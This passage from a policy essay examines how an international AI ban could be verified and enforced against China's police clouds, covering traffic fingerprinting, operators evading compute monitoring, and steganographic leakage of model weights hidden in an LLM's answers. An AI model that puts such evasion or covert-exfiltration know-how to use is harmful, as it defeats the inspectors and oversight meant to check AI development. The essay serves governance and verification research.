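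Scher and Thiergart find this promising because existing technology could probably do it, but they also see many drawbacks. One is that developers are learning to train models over slower connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

Inspectors could also look for signs of training in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the data came from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work.

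*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of all the traffic, which is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal the data. The device would send only the hashes to the inspectors, and an optical splitter would give the operator a copy of that signal to confirm that nothing else leaks.

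The inspectors can later pick hashes at random and demand the original data. The operator sends the data to a separate secure facility, where computers check the work without showing its content to the inspectors. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

Using the method on the police cloud would force the operator to keep all the original data for as long as the agreement requires. If each frame took up 100 kilobytes, the video search would add about 72 terabytes a day, or 26 petabytes a year. To keep their own secrets from the Americans, police who now delete footage after a month would have to store images of the public for much longer.

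The device would also suit a small site because hidden data would leak out more slowly. An operator could still smuggle out information by hiding it in an LLM's answers, at roughly 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the police department's 350 chips would need more than three years, so a police cloud would be a poor place to steal a model from or to run a secret AI project for users elsewhere. Guards or cameras would still be necessary because someone could carry a disk out of the building.

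Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Ansari rates 20 other methods and finds that physical inspection is ready now, while meters inside chips and cryptographic proofs of training still need research. Chip meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

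In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about larger data centres. They describe six ways to check compliance, and the three that need the least preparation are whistleblowers, interviews and spying. They expect that operators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. China's security services would thus face the most intrusive checks in the first years of an agreement. Beijing could reasonably ask to postpone inspections of police sites until the less intrusive technical methods worked, but the United States would have to trust China until then.

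### What Chinese secrecy law would allow

Chinese law defines state secrets very broadly. They are matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that only certain people may know for a set period, in the translation in LexisNexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). The law's list of secret matters includes criminal investigations and work to protect state security, so much of the material in a police cloud could qualify. Civil servants must also protect "work secrets", a separate category of internal information, according to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*

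The State Secrets Law mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to secrets, as Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains. The companies that build police clouds would be among them. The Data Security Law of 2021 also bars anyone from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The technical body might not count as either, but a cautious company would ask officials before giving it data.

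These laws would not stop a leadership that wanted a treaty. The State Secrets Law puts the Party in charge of secrecy, and the legislature can move fast. It passed the 2024 revision after two readings instead of the usual three, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The laws would matter more during negotiations, because a security ministry could cite them to argue against a draft treaty.

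China has accepted some treaty inspections and resisted others. Its chemical industry has been open to routine international inspections since the late 1990s. But in the talks on a nuclear test ban, China opposed letting countries use their own intelligence to trigger inspections, and it wanted a large majority to approve each one. The final text requires 30 votes out of 51. In 2026 Chen Yixin, Qing Yuan and Gao Wen all described how they want AI governed, but none said whether foreigners should inspect Chinese data centres. If Beijing treated AI as it treated nuclear testing, it would accept regular visits to agreed sites more readily than surprise inspections based on American intelligence.

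### Chinese inspectors in American buildings

The same rules would apply to the United States. If the Federal Bureau of Investigation or the National Security Agency had a cluster above the size limit, it would have to go on the register, and Chinese inspectors could ask to see it. American officials would dislike this as much as Chinese officials would.

Both governments would therefore want generous exceptions for sensitive sites, and might easily agree on them. Such a deal would protect China's police clouds, but it would put the lightest checks on the agencies best able to hide a banned AI project.

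China's security services would also benefit from inspections. Beijing would receive all the technical body's information about American clusters, and its inspectors would review the code and data of American training runs above the Monitored Threshold. American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese companies do, so there would be more to learn from inspecting them. A ministry that gathers foreign intelligence might think this worth some exposure at home.

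### Surveillance as a way to enforce the ban

To enforce a ban, governments must find chips and watch researchers, and China already has many of the tools to do so. Scher and colleagues suggest that national authorities trace chip sales, interview technicians, run sting operations and monitor the black market. Chinese police can also draw on travel, bank and phone records, as well as grid workers who know what is in their neighbourhoods. The algorithm registry already shows officials which companies offer many of the most important AI services.

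Researchers would be even easier to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the world's top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The papers on three leading Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2) together list 544 contributors. If the police assigned five people to watch each contributor, as they sometimes do with dissidents around sensitive dates, they would need 2,720 watchers, a small number for a state with millions of people on its watch lists.

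China could probably enforce a ban on private companies better than most countries. Chip smuggling into China is weak evidence against this, because the smugglers broke American rules that Beijing did not want to enforce. Local governments are a better reason for doubt, because officials who have paid for a data centre might leave it off the register, just as they hide other problems from their superiors.

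China's domestic surveillance would not reassure Washington that the Chinese state itself was obeying the ban. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, imagines China announcing that its citizens have handed in their chips, and says it is "kind of hard" for outsiders to check. Police who can use surveillance to find a hidden cluster in a warehouse can also use it to guard a government laboratory and identify anyone who talks about it, which would make official cheating easier to conceal.

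### Would a ban strengthen authoritarian rule?

Critics can object that a ban would give governments dangerous new powers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they argue that the present course is much worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, they say, one to ten people might hold unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

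The Party would be very unlikely to leave such a system in a company's hands. In China, the equivalent danger would be a few leaders who controlled an obedient superintelligence and no longer needed officers, informants or censors, any of whom might refuse an order. A register of chips is a small danger by comparison, so this part of the reply holds at least as well for China as for the United States.

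The reply holds even if superintelligence never arrives, as long as AI keeps improving. Better agents and robots would still give the Party more control than it has now, and a ban would block many of them. The reply fails if AI is about to stall on its own, because governments would then gain new powers to prevent something that was not going to happen.

Scher and colleagues also propose safeguards, such as narrow legal powers, transparency and the approval of several countries. These would protect people much less in China, where an engineer followed by police under the treaty could not turn to an independent court or newspaper. The American veto covers the technical body's decisions, not what Chinese police do with their own files. No article stops the police from taking information collected to enforce the ban and using it for other purposes.

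Still, the Chinese police already have most of these powers, so a ban would add less to police powers in China than in a country whose government does not track its researchers. But it would give China's surveillance foreign approval, because a treaty would require China to watch its engineers. The United States would also depend on Chinese police to find hidden chips, which would give it a reason to say less about what else those police were doing.
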